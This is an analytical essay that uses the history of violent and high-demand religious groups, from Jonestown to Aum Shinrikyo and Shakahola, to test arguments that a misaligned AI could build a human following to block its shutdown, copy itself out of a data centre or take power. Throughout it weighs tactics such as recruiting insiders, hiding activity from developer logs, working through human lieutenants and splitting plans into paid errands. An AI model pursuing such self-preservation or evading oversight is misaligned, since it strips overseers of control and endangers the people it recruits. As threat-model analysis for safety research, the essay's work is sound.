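*New Religious Movements and Violence* (Bromley, 2005) reports that fewer than two dozen groups had been involved in murders or suicides with several deaths since the 1970s. Over 2,000 religious groups were active in the United States alone, and half of them had started since 1960. If two dozen violent groups had all been among those thousand or so newer American groups, about 2.4% of the newer groups would have turned deadly. The true share is probably lower, because some of the violent groups were foreign and many peaceful ones had broken up before anyone could count them.

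But the count leaves out failed attacks, beatings, and children who died because a group distrusted doctors. The 2,000 groups also include many that ask little of their members, so the rate among high-demand groups must be higher. Nobody has a complete list of high-demand groups.

Most groups are peaceful largely because their leaders never ask for violence. Even an accurate rate of violence among groups would therefore be of little use in predicting what followers will do when a leader does ask. An AI that wanted someone hurt would resemble the rare leader who asks, so the relevant figure would be how often followers comply. Nobody knows that figure, because a request that everyone refuses seldom becomes public.

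### Causes inside and outside the group

Apocalyptic belief alone doesn't explain why a group turns violent, since Jehovah's Witnesses and Seventh-day Adventists expect the end of the world and don't attack anyone. Early explanations each picked out one feature of the group, and some picked this belief because people who think the world is about to end may see little reason to obey its laws. Bromley and Melton (2002), in *Violence and Religion in Perspective*, summarise a narrower version by Thomas Robbins, who thought the volatile belief was that existing society is evil and rapidly getting worse, so that only a catastrophe can put it right.

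Charismatic leadership alone doesn't explain why groups turn violent, since nonviolent leaders such as Martin Luther King were charismatic too. Bromley thinks how a leader rules matters more. Some leaders withdraw from their followers to seem mysterious, and then nobody tells them when they are wrong. Some invent crises or keep changing the doctrine to make members more dependent on them.

Marc Galanter, the psychiatrist who studied the Unification Church's workshops, looked for what four violent groups had in common. He found that each was isolated, had a grandiose and paranoid leader, and controlled nearly everything its members did. In each case, he found, the government had also failed to act early against illegal conduct.

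John Hall, the sociologist who reanalysed Kanter's data on communes, put more weight on outsiders. He and two colleagues accepted that isolation, apocalyptic belief and a charismatic leader make a group more prone to violence, but they thought violence also required a conflict. Typically, former members and relatives ally with reporters and officials, and the group either fights them or escapes through collective suicide. Robbins and Dick Anthony divided the causes into internal and external, and thought the two usually worked together. Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, distinguished groups that outsiders assault from "fragile" groups, whose leaders turn to violence because their own failures threaten everything the group is working for.

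Bromley's model describes how a conflict escalates:

1. Latent tension. The group's way of life contradicts that of the surrounding society, but the two may have little to do with each other.
2. Nascent conflict. Each side finds the other troublesome, but neither has organised against it.
3. Intensified conflict. Both sides recruit allies, become more radical and see each other as dangerous.
4. Dramatic denouement. At least one side decides that it can't survive alongside the other. It then leaves for good, sometimes by mass suicide, or goes to battle.

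Either side can compromise or back down at any stage, and one of them nearly always does. Negotiation defused a growing conflict between federal authorities and the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American group. An armed group called the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord surrendered when federal agents confronted it. Stuart Wright credits many peaceful outcomes to third parties who restrain the authorities or persuade the group that it can defend itself in court.

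This model is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because it counts a conflict as having reached the last stage only once somebody has taken drastic action. Bromley doubts that anyone can predict violence from objective measures. According to *Violence and new religions* (Cimino, 2002), his reason is that violence depends on whether the group thinks it is under attack, which may have little to do with the actual pressure on it.

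### Five groups whose members died

The outside pressure on Jonestown was slight compared with the response. Relatives had campaigned against Jones, and in November 1978 Congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate. Jones's men murdered Ryan and four of his companions, and over 900 people at the settlement were dead within hours. Barker notes that the community had already rehearsed the suicide several times, so the plan existed before Ryan's visit, though the visit may explain the timing. She also points out that the critics who watched for dangerous cults had not written about the People's Temple before 1978.

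Waco is the best evidence that outside pressure can lead a group to violence. David Koresh led the Branch Davidians, an offshoot of the Seventh-day Adventists based near Waco, Texas, who believed that the apocalypse would begin with an attack on them. From 1989 he taught that he had to father children with women in the community, including some under-age girls. This drove some members to leave, and ex-members and relatives complained about him to several agencies. The federal firearms bureau suspected weapons offences and also received false reports of drug-making and a planned mass suicide. In February 1993, when the bureau wanted a publicised success that might protect its budget, its agents raided the community. People on both sides died, and the believers took the raid for the prophesied attack. After a seven-week siege the FBI sent in tear gas, and 74 residents died in the fire that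 followed. Bromley attributes the deaths mainly to outside provocation, but this account is incomplete because an official inquiry concluded in 2000 that Davidians had started the fire.

The Solar Temple faced internal and external troubles at the same time. The technician who had faked the apparitions of the "masters" left, other defectors threatened to expose the leaders' finances, and recruitment collapsed. Two members were arrested over illegal weapons, and the police investigated the group after wrongly linking it to anonymous threats against politicians. The leaders decided they were victims of a vast conspiracy. In October 1994, 53 members and former members died in Switzerland and Quebec. Some killed themselves, but others seem to have been executed as traitors. Another 21 members died in similar events by 1997. The group had about 500 members in 1989, so the large majority took no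 part.

Heaven's Gate had hardly any enemies, and external pressure explains almost none of its members' suicides in 1997. The group had more than 200 members in the mid-1970s but shrank after it went into hiding. When Bonnie Nettles, one of its two founders, died of cancer in 1985, the group could no longer teach that members would enter heaven in their living bodies, so it began to describe the body as a container that could be discarded. By 1997 only a few long-standing members were left, and they had little contact with outsiders. They tried one last time to warn the public, met with indifference and ridicule, and killed themselves when a comet appeared. Turnover may explain more of what happened than external pressure does, since nearly everyone who might have objected had left years before.

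The Kenyan preacher Paul Mackenzie moved his followers to Shakahola Forest and told them to starve themselves so they could meet Jesus. The deaths continued for more than two years, until police acted on a tip from a rights group in April 2023. Kenya's human rights commission puts the death toll at 429, according to Africanews' *Kenyan starvation cult leader convicted of radicalisation* (2026). Children were to die first, then women, then men, and Mackenzie last. Guards stopped people from leaving, and children were tied up and punished for trying to eat, according to Pulse's *Shakahola Cult Leader Paul Mackenzie Sentenced to 200 Years Over 191 Murders* (2026).

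The authorities could have put more pressure on Mackenzie. 444's *Több mint 200 embert éheztethetett halálra egy szektavezér Kenyában* (2024) reports that prosecutors charged him over his extremist views in 2017, but the court acquitted him. In 2019 he was linked to the deaths of two children who had been starved, suffocated and buried in the forest, and he was released on bail. This fits Galanter's point about governments that fail to act better than Hall's account of escalating conflict, though the prosecutions may have helped convince Mackenzie that the state was his enemy.

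In October 2026 the High Court in Mombasa, Kenya, convicted Mackenzie and 28 others of 191 murders, all but one of them of children. It rejected the claim that the fasting was voluntary and on 6 November sentenced him to 200 years in prison, according to Radio Generation's *Paul Mackenzie sentenced to 200 years over Shakahola deaths* (2026). The judge refused to impose the death penalty, partly because some of the convicts might regard it as a reward. On 26 November another court convicted him of radicalisation and facilitating a terrorist act. Directions in that case are set for 25 January 2027, according to the Rio Times' *Kenyan Cult Leader Convicted of Terrorism* (2026). On 27 November a different judge at the High Court in Mombasa from the one in the murder case found him guilty of 123 counts of manslaughter but acquitted 60 of his co-accused. Kahawatungu's *Mackenzie, 29 others convicted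 of manslaughter in Shakahola saga* (2026) reports that prosecutors intend to appeal against those acquittals. Mackenzie also faces charges over 52 more bodies found at a nearby village.

All five groups had a leader whom members could not overrule and a community with few outside ties. Outside pressure ranged from an armed siege at Waco to almost nothing at Heaven's Gate, so it doesn't seem necessary. But these cases can't show that such a leader and isolation are enough to lead to deaths, because researchers chose groups in which people had died, and many peaceful groups have the same features.

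These five cases also show less obedience than the death tolls suggest. Jones's men shot people who ran, Mackenzie posted guards, and the Solar Temple's leaders had some of their own members killed. Each group needed a smaller number of people on the spot who would use force on the rest. An AI that wanted helpers would gain nothing from a mass suicide, since nearly all the dead in them were members or their children.

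### What followers have made possible

Scientology's Operation Snow White is closer to what a misaligned AI might want. In the 1970s L. Ron Hubbard, the founder, wanted the government's files about his church. The church's Guardian's Office, under his wife Mary Sue Hubbard, had members take jobs in American agencies. One of them, Gerald Wolfe, became a clerk-typist at the Internal Revenue Service in Washington. He and Michael Meisner, who directed him for the church, entered offices after hours and copied thousands of pages.

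Wolfe needed only an ordinary job with access to the building and a willingness to use that access for the church. But the operation depended on everyone staying loyal. After FBI agents caught Wolfe and Meisner with false passes in 1976, the church hid Meisner and eventually put him under guard. He escaped in 1977 and told the FBI about the operation. The courts convicted 11 Scientologists, including Mary Sue Hubbard. Prosecutors named her husband as a co-conspirator but never charged him.

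The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, built a commune in Oregon in the early 1980s and fell out with their neighbours over land and building permits. In 1984 they tried to take control of the county government by bringing in thousands of homeless people as potential voters, but the county blocked the newcomers' registration. A small circle around Ma Anand Sheela, Rajneesh's secretary, had meanwhile caused an outbreak of food poisoning in the county's main town to test a plan to keep other voters at home on election day. The outbreak made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

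Most people in the commune knew nothing about the attack, and health officials at first blamed careless restaurant workers. The truth came out only in 1985, when Sheela fled and Rajneesh accused her. He denied having known about it, and people still argue over whether that was true. About a dozen people in a commune of several thousand carried out the attack, but they failed to win the election.

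The Unification Church did not need violence to get money and influence in Japan. In March 2026, the Tokyo High Court found that the church had inflicted losses of ¥7.4 billion on at least 506 people between 1973 and 2016, according to The Japan News' *Former Unification Church Files Special Appeal to Supreme Court* (2026). That is nearly ¥15 million each, about three years of an average Japanese salary. A lower court had put the total at ¥20.4 billion. The church objected that about ¥18.6 billion of this came from settlements, and that settlements don't prove it did anything illegal. Neither court's total includes money that members gave and never tried to get back. The Japan News' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order; Liquification Process to Begin* (2026) puts the church's assets in 2022 at ¥118.1 billion.

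Members also volunteered in election campaigns. In 2022 the governing Liberal Democratic Party asked its members of parliament about their dealings with the church, and 179 of 379 reported some contact. The party asked because a man whose mother had given the church most of the family's money had shot and killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe, whom he associated with the church. Despite these political ties, in 2023 the government asked a court to dissolve the church, and the Supreme Court made the order final on 22 June 2026, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church* (2026). Believers can still meet and worship as a private association, but a liquidator now controls the church's assets.

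### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum went furthest of these groups in building weapons. Shoko Asahara started it as a yoga class in Tokyo in 1984. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and claimed around 30,000 in Russia. Most lived at home and attended classes, but a core of somewhat more than a thousand "renunciates" had handed over their property, cut family ties and moved into its compounds. Aum got money from the renunciates, from selling initiations, and from businesses such as a chain of discount computer shops where believers worked for almost nothing. Some estimates put its wealth at $1 billion, though its bankruptcy later yielded only a small fraction of that.

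Aum's first killings were unrelated to its weapons research. In 1988 a member died during harsh religious training, and the leaders hid the death to protect Aum's application for legal recognition. A few months later they killed a member who knew about it and wanted to leave. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Robbins lists irreversible acts and shared risks among the things that make a group volatile. Everyone who took part in these murders could expect a death sentence if any of the others talked, so each had good reason to stay and go along with the next crime.

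Asahara ordered work on biological weapons in 1990, soon after his humiliating election defeat, and Aum took up chemical weapons a few years later. The group had already recruited people who could work on them. Hideo Murai, who ran its science programme, had studied astrophysics and worked for a steel company. Seiichi Endo had been a graduate student in biology at Kyoto University, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Other senior members were doctors. These recruits had joined for spiritual reasons, often before Aum had any interest in weapons, and Asahara later gave them new tasks.

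The most detailed study of these programmes was published in 2011 by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, with Marc Sageman and other colleagues. They interviewed former senior members, including some awaiting execution, and judged the biological programme a failure. It lasted several years and included several attempted attacks, but nobody is known to have died in them and the public didn't notice. The chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. In June 1994 Aum used nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, partly to kill judges who were hearing a case against it. Eight people died, and the police spent months suspecting an innocent man whose wife was among the victims. The attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed 14 people, one of whom died in 2020, and injured thousands.

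Danzig and his colleagues thought Aum's hierarchy had both helped and harmed it. Asahara could start a programme, fund it and assign people to it without persuading anybody. When the top members turned to violence, they easily got others to join them, and they persuaded, isolated or killed those who objected. But the same hierarchy distorted how Aum developed its weapons and judged its progress. Asahara promoted people for devotion, and he relied on his own disciples rather than better-qualified outsiders, who might have told him that a project was hopeless. Endo kept control of the biological work despite repeated failures.

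Aum also wasted a lot of skill. Murai took an interest in machines that were supposed to cause earthquakes. Members planned to make a thousand rifles but finished only one. They bought a military helicopter in Russia but never used it in an attack. The main chemical plant was meant to produce on an enormous scale but never worked properly. Accidents injured the people working on the weapons, but they carried on.

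The police were slow to act, partly because they were wary of interfering with a religion, but even the prospect of a search disrupted Aum's work. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported suspicious chemical traces near one of its compounds, and the leaders hurriedly destroyed most of their stock. They prepared the subway attack in about two days because they expected a raid, which came on 22 March. With more time, they might have killed many more people.

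Danzig and his colleagues compared living with such groups to Russian roulette, because most attempts fail but a few succeed. Aum's record suggests that a series of absurd failures is poor evidence that a group is harmless. But no other new religious movement is known to have built up a similar weapons program, so nobody can say how often a group with Aum's money and talent would succeed.

### What an AI would supply and what it would lack

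The Guardian's Office, Sheela's circle and Aum's weapons makers were each a small group that worked in secret inside a much larger one. The larger group provided money and cover, and most of its members knew nothing about the secret work. Each small group had people with useful skills or jobs, who were not used to contradicting the leadership. Conspiracies that nobody discovered could have looked quite different.

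An AI might be able to find an inner circle by making gradually larger requests of many users and noting who agreed. Holding the circle together would be harder. Aum's killers lived together and had committed murder together, and each knew that the others could get him hanged by confessing. A user who does an AI a favour alone at home has no accomplice who would suffer if he confessed.

Secrecy is the condition an AI would most clearly lack, at least while its developer runs it. Sheela could plan a crime in private, but anything a commercial chatbot asks of its users stays in its developer's logs. An AI could avoid this by running on equipment that nobody monitored, but then it would already have much of what it might want followers for. A disillusioned user could also give investigators his transcripts, whereas Meisner had to persuade the FBI with his memory and his knowledge of the files.

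Money would be less of a problem. An AI doesn't have to run a compound or feed a thousand renunciates, and it might earn money online or ask for donations. It would still need people to rent buildings and receive deliveries. The losses of Unification Church donors in Japan show how much believers will give, but the church took decades to collect that money, and its members dealt with donors in person.

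An AI could supply expertise most easily, which would reduce its need to convert scientists. But technical projects also require practical experience, whose importance Danzig and his colleagues stressed. People usually get it by working alongside someone who already has it. An AI that only wanted files copied or a machine plugged in would just need somebody like Wolfe, who was valuable because of where he worked. Since most users don't work anywhere useful, it would have to attract a great many of them or concentrate on the few who do.

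A leader whom nobody can contradict seems to help a group only at first. He can get a project started quickly, but the obedient people around him tend to hide bad news. A disciple who believes his teacher can't be wrong sees a failed experiment as his own fault, and he may lose his position if he reports it. Leaders who have withdrawn from ordinary members are especially likely to hear only what their lieutenants choose to tell them.

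An AI could avoid some of this. It might understand the technical work better than Asahara did, and it could ask ten followers separately what had happened and compare their answers. It wouldn't need to promote a flatterer out of vanity, though a system trained to please people might be slow to tell a devoted follower that his work was bad. But it would depend on its followers even more than Asahara did for news of anything it couldn't observe, since he could at least walk into the laboratory. If a follower were too frightened or too devoted to admit that he had never got into the server room, the AI might plan its next step as if he had. It could encourage followers to report failures and argue with its plans, but some of them would probably then question the purpose of the plans too.

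## The argument that an AI could raise a following, premise by premise

Hubbard and Asahara had devoted followers before they asked anyone to commit a crime. Two posts on the forum LessWrong argue that an AI could gain power in roughly the same order. The more detailed one, *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, describes an AI that understands history and psychology very well, has goals its developers didn't intend, and can talk to a great many people. It can run only in a few large data centres, so people could still switch it off, and they would if they caught it trying to seize infrastructure. Its safest plan is therefore to first win a protective layer of support, the "cocoon", and to seek physical power only when shutting it down has become politically very difficult.

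In the post's story, the AI gives different people different reasons to back it. Devotees get something like a religion, which more sceptical people can take as a metaphor for a profitable partnership with machines. The most cynical conclude that the AI will win anyway, so they had better join early, and they see no point in disillusioning the devotees. The author is very uncertain about all this. In another version of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, the author expects the cocoon to be more sophisticated than "a mere AI cult", which would have limited appeal.

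*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could rely on a few capable people instead of a mass movement. It points out that Lenin and Hitler took over whole countries with only human abilities, and suggests that an AI could help several ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress.

Put together, the strongest version of the argument has six premises:

1. A misaligned AI would gain from having human helpers.
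2. It can reach and befriend a very large number of people.
3. It can turn some of those attachments into costly service.
4. It can keep enough followers for long enough.
5. It can coordinate them without anyone noticing in time.
6. It can get something from them that matters.

How much each premise must establish depends on the AI's goal. To stop a shutdown through public pressure, it needs many sympathisers who will complain and vote, which they can do openly. To get a copy of itself out of a data centre, it may need only one person, but that person has to take a serious risk and keep it secret.

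### Why an AI would want people at all

A human ally could rent a building in his own name and fill it with servers, and it would look to the authorities like any other small business.

An AI capable of secretly running a following might not need one. It could break into computers itself, or get other AI systems to help. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects AI to surpass people at mathematics and programming long before it surpasses them at persuasion, because evolution has been improving human persuasion for a very long time. If he is right, an AI would have less use for a following by the time it could raise one.

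The Memetic Cocoon replies that there must be a gap between the two abilities, since some people have won over entire populations and no person could take control of all physical infrastructure. But this doesn't show how long the gap would last for an AI, and the paper concedes that its scenario depends on a long gap. I think the premise is sound for physical access and political support, because skill at programming doesn't supply them, at least until robots are common.

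Another reader asked what an AI would do with power if it still needed people to keep civilisation running. The reply was that it would persuade everyone it was safe, speed up the building of robots, and take over once the robots could replace us. That plan would take years, so the AI would have to keep its supporters for that long.

### From users to helpers

Randomised trials have shown that a chatbot's manner can make users more attached to it, which is good evidence that an AI can befriend people. But it may befriend the wrong people. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* thought that the people he had seen declare their love for GPT-4o or Claude were mostly older, and that about four-fifths were women. He thought the engineers and security experts an AI would want seemed resistant. This is one man's impression of people who post about their feelings, and it overlooks how useful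 people without technical expertise can be. Gerald Wolfe, for example, infiltrated the Internal Revenue Service for Scientology as a clerk-typist.

There is much less evidence that attachment leads people to make sacrifices to serve an AI. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites people with "AI psychosis", some of whom have wrecked their lives while acting in an AI's interest. But someone whose life is falling apart is unlikely to carry out a careful plan, and much of what such people do serves their own delusions. The paper accepts that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Its prediction that smarter models will sway healthier people is a guess.

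A reader also objected that persuasion takes more than words. Charles Manson, whose followers committed several murders in 1969, used drugs and power games on them. The same sentence also has a different effect coming from a large, frightening man than from a child. Someone replied that an AI can use voice and video too, or find a charismatic person to speak for it.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this step. OpenAI says that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). There seems to be no good measurement of how many have long personal conversations with it, but if 1% do, that is 12 million people. If one in 10,000 of those has a job with access to something the AI needs, such as a server room, that is 1,200 people.

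| Share who become committed helpers | Helpers among 12 million users | Helpers with useful access |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, roughly the share of Unification Church workshop guests who were members two years later | 480,000 | 48 |
| 0.5%, the upper limit for everyone who visited one of the church's centres | 60,000 | 6 |
| One in a million | 12 | 0.001 |

Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 spiral personas roughly supports the lowest rate. If one in 1,000 of their users would have committed a crime for the persona, that is ten people, or slightly under one in a million of the assumed 12 million. The one in 1,000 is a guess, and an AI that set out to recruit might do better than these personas, which probably had no plan.

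The conversion rate affects the result far more than the other assumptions do. Varying the share of users in long personal conversations from 0.1% to 10% changes the result by a factor of 100, while lowering the conversion rate from the workshop rate to one in a million changes it by a factor of 40,000. The AI would have to convert about one user in 1,200 for the expected number of helpers with useful access to reach one. That rate is nearly 50 times lower than the workshop rate but more than 800 times higher than one in a million. No experiment has measured the real rate, so nobody should be very confident that the argument succeeds or fails.

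If the AI could identify the 1,200 people with useful jobs, it could also concentrate on them. At any given rate, it would still expect the same number of useful helpers but leave far fewer witnesses.

The workshop rate is a poor guide to what a chatbot could achieve, because the church's guests had already accepted a recruiter's invitation. Branches also treated guests differently, so a rate measured in one may not even apply to another. According to The Spectator (1984), someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, while in San Francisco she got a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

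The most important difference is that the guests were deciding whether to join a legal community that would give them housing and friends, while an AI's helper might have to commit a crime alone and get nothing for it. A chatbot can talk with someone for months, while the church had only days, so the chatbot's recruitment rate could conceivably be higher, but the other differences all suggest it would be lower.

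### What an AI can copy from human groups

High-demand groups used many different means of winning and keeping people, and an AI can reproduce some of them much more fully than others.

| Mechanism | Can an AI copy it? | What it could do, and the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | At scale | Talk to everyone at any hour, though users know this takes it no effort |
| Memory | At scale | Recall years of a user's confidences, unless the provider deletes them |
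| Tailored doctrine | At scale | Give each user a mission that suits him, though users who compare their missions may find contradictions |
| Staged requests | At scale | Ask for slightly more each week and record who agrees, which leaves a pattern in the logs |
| Isolation | In part | Criticise a user's friends and fill his evenings, but not stop anyone from visiting him |
| Proof of special status | In part | Show great knowledge and skill, which don't by themselves give it a right to command |
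| Fellowship | In part | Introduce users to one another or simulate other members, who can never turn up in person |
| Shared living | Needs people present | Suggest that followers share a house, which one of them would have to rent and run |
| Physical control | Needs people present | Give orders to guards, if it already has followers willing to be guards |
| Touch | Needs people present | Describe a hug |
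| Visible sacrifice | Needs people present | Praise other followers' sacrifices, but not give up a job or savings of its own |

Attention and memory mainly produce attachment, whereas shared living helped to turn believers into full-time workers.

### Keeping followers, and keeping them quiet

Studies that followed cult members over time found that most leave within a few years. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* argues that if cults did hold on to people, exponential growth would have let them take over the world long ago. But growth also depends on how fast a group recruits, so a cult could keep every member and still stay small. An AI could easily replace members who leave, though that would not help with a task that takes one person years.

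People who leave can also report what they know. If half of the remaining members left each year, the 48 useful helpers from the workshop scenario would fall to 12 after two years, and 36 would have left. If each leaver independently had a 10% chance of telling the police or the developer, the chance that all 36 would keep quiet is about 2%. With four leavers, it would be about 66%. An AI that needs secrecy therefore has a reason to keep its following small, although a small following gives it fewer people to fall back on.

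An AI could try to reduce the risk from followers who leave by giving each person a task that looks harmless, so that nobody has much to report. Some people would also keep quiet out of shame or because they had broken the law themselves.

A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* thought that five slightly above-average people with different skills would be formidable if they could trust one another through an AI they all trusted. That may be the most plausible size for such a group. People who would never otherwise work together might do so for the AI's sake. Five people are easier to hide than 500, but each would be hard to replace and would have to rely on what the AI said about the other four.

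Public campaigning needs less secrecy. The Memetic Cocoon argues that people are much more alert to open threats than to gradual changes in opinion, and that democracies protect new movements because they respect people's right to make up their own minds. It also argues that an AI will always have some low-risk way to shift beliefs a little. Each step may be low-risk, but the risks add up. If each of a thousand steps has an independent 0.1% chance of exposure, the chance of being exposed at least once is about 63%.

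### Human lieutenants

An AI could work through a person to get much of what it can't supply itself. That person could rent the house, run the meetings and embrace the newcomers, while the AI wrote the sermons. A developer who searched the AI's logs for a request repeated across thousands of conversations would miss this arrangement, because only one user would be discussing it with the AI.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes something similar on the scale of a country. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and the author thinks an AI could be as patient. The author admits that most people with ambitions like Lenin's fail, and suggests that the AI back many of them.

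Backing many people has drawbacks. If one aspiring leader in 50 managed to build a lasting group, an AI would need to back about 150 of them to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Nearly all of them would fail, and each would have a record of the AI's advice. They might not find it suspicious, though, because chatbots are meant to help people with their ambitions. Other ambitious people would have AI advisers too. One reader of the post thought that this would draw more competitors into politics and spread power more evenly.

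Controlling the lieutenant would be a bigger problem. He has the members' loyalty and the group's bank account, and he can get his next sermon from a rival chatbot or announce that God now speaks to him directly. The AI can influence him only through his belief in it, his need for its advice, and any secrets he has told it. He will probably go along with the AI's plans as long as they also bring him followers and money. He is most likely to refuse a request that would put his own position at risk, as hiding a stolen model might well do.

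The two posts disagree about the most obvious lieutenants, the people who run AI companies. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* treats them as the first targets, because they expect AI to turn out well and are biased in favour of what they helped to build. An AI with their support could spread spyware through the code it writes for its users. *The Memetic Cocoon* argues that winning over a small circle inside the company is a bad plan. Unless the AI persuaded all the important people at about the same time, the company could split, and alarmed outsiders such as legislators or foreign governments could still have the AI shut down. The second view seems more convincing to me for an AI that wants lasting protection, but one that only wanted to delay its retirement for a few months might need just one executive.

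### Paying people instead

An AI doesn't need devoted followers for many tasks, because it can pay people to do them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) hire people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent helping to run a convention that noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

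Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 jobs publicly listed on the site on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the jobs had attracted 50,953 applications. At least 99 of the jobs were posted through channels meant for software, but a person may have been behind any of them, and workers had no reliable way to tell.

So far, few people seem to have earned much. Of the 37 jobs marked completed, 35 had no record of anyone filling a place. A WIRED reporter who offered to work for $5 an hour made nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. When he hesitated over one delivery job, the agent offering it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

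Most of the employers may also be human. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a later analysis of 779 listings, 87% of which were labelled "human", and the site's founder agrees that people post most of them. But the labels are unreliable. In February, all 99 of the jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar traced to software channels were also labelled "human".

Some people will accept a paid job without knowing its purpose. Someone in Porto accepted €9 to walk in slow circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it, although the listing gave no reason. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules to catch listings for shadier jobs, such as creating fraudulent accounts, impersonating people and getting past login checks. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, with one false positive, but the site had no such screening.

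An AI with money could therefore divide a plan into errands that each look innocent. A thousand errands at $25 each would cost $25,000, and paying for them would be much easier than befriending a thousand people. The AI would still have to find workers who turned up and did the job.

Devoted followers still have the advantage over hired contractors when a job can't be made to look innocent or needs years of secrecy. An engineer who has spent a year coming to believe that his employer's model is his friend may already want to save it, and he would go on helping even if the AI's bank account were frozen. But while a contractor usually does only what the listing asks, a devotee may act on his own initiative in ways that help no one, as the QAnon follower who blocked a bridge did.

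If an AI can pay people to run its errands, it needs followers mainly for work that involves serious personal risk. But the evidence that attachment would be enough to make people take such risks is weaker than for any other kind of service.

### What followers could get for it

A crowd could protect an AI by making its shutdown unpopular, as GPT-4o's users did for about six months. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* scores several conditions out of ten by how much they favour its scenario. It gives 8 to how unthinkable it would be to shut down or severely restrict AI as a whole, but only 2 to how far a movement around an AI already protects it from being shut down. The scores are subjective, but the difference is important because society's dependence on AI doesn't protect any particular model while the company can offer a replacement.

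An AI might still gain something important from a short delay. If a campaign kept it running for three more months, it could use that time to find one helper with the right job. That helper could do more for it than the whole crowd if he managed to copy it to a computer outside the company's control. But the copy would need expensive hardware, and The Memetic Cocoon assumes that the AI can't run elsewhere without losing much of its ability. In that case, a stolen copy would be of little use.

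### Logs, retraining and rival advisers

A commercial chatbot's logs are useful against it only if someone looks for the right pattern, and its provider may not want to. The Memetic Cocoon argues that companies will tolerate manipulative behaviour if it keeps customers engaged, but judges this danger somewhat smaller after OpenAI limited users' access to GPT-4o.

A provider could also retrain the AI to have different aims while keeping roughly the same voice, which police can't do to a guru they arrest. The provider wouldn't have to find any followers first. If followers kept talking to the new version, it might tell them to stop. An AI that expected to be retrained could give its followers instructions in advance, but it couldn't correct those instructions later or answer anyone's doubts.

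An AI that ran on its followers' computers would escape the provider's logs and retraining, but it would lose access to the provider's hundreds of millions of users and have to recruit from far fewer people.

The third limit is that users can ask another AI. Someone whose chatbot has told him to copy a file can paste the request into a rival chatbot and ask whether it seems sensible. The Memetic Cocoon scenario more or less assumes that one AI is far ahead of the rest, and rates the present world only 2 out of 10 on that condition. It also accepts that if many developers could build an AI capable of taking over, and there were quicker ways to take over than persuasion, one of those AIs would probably try a quicker way first.

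I expect a second opinion from another chatbot to stop some people, but it may not always work. Models differ greatly in how readily they endorse delusions, and users of spiral personas got models from several companies to adopt the same character. The second chatbot also has only the user's account, which will be honest if he wants to be talked out of something but can omit details, such as the password, if he has made up his mind.
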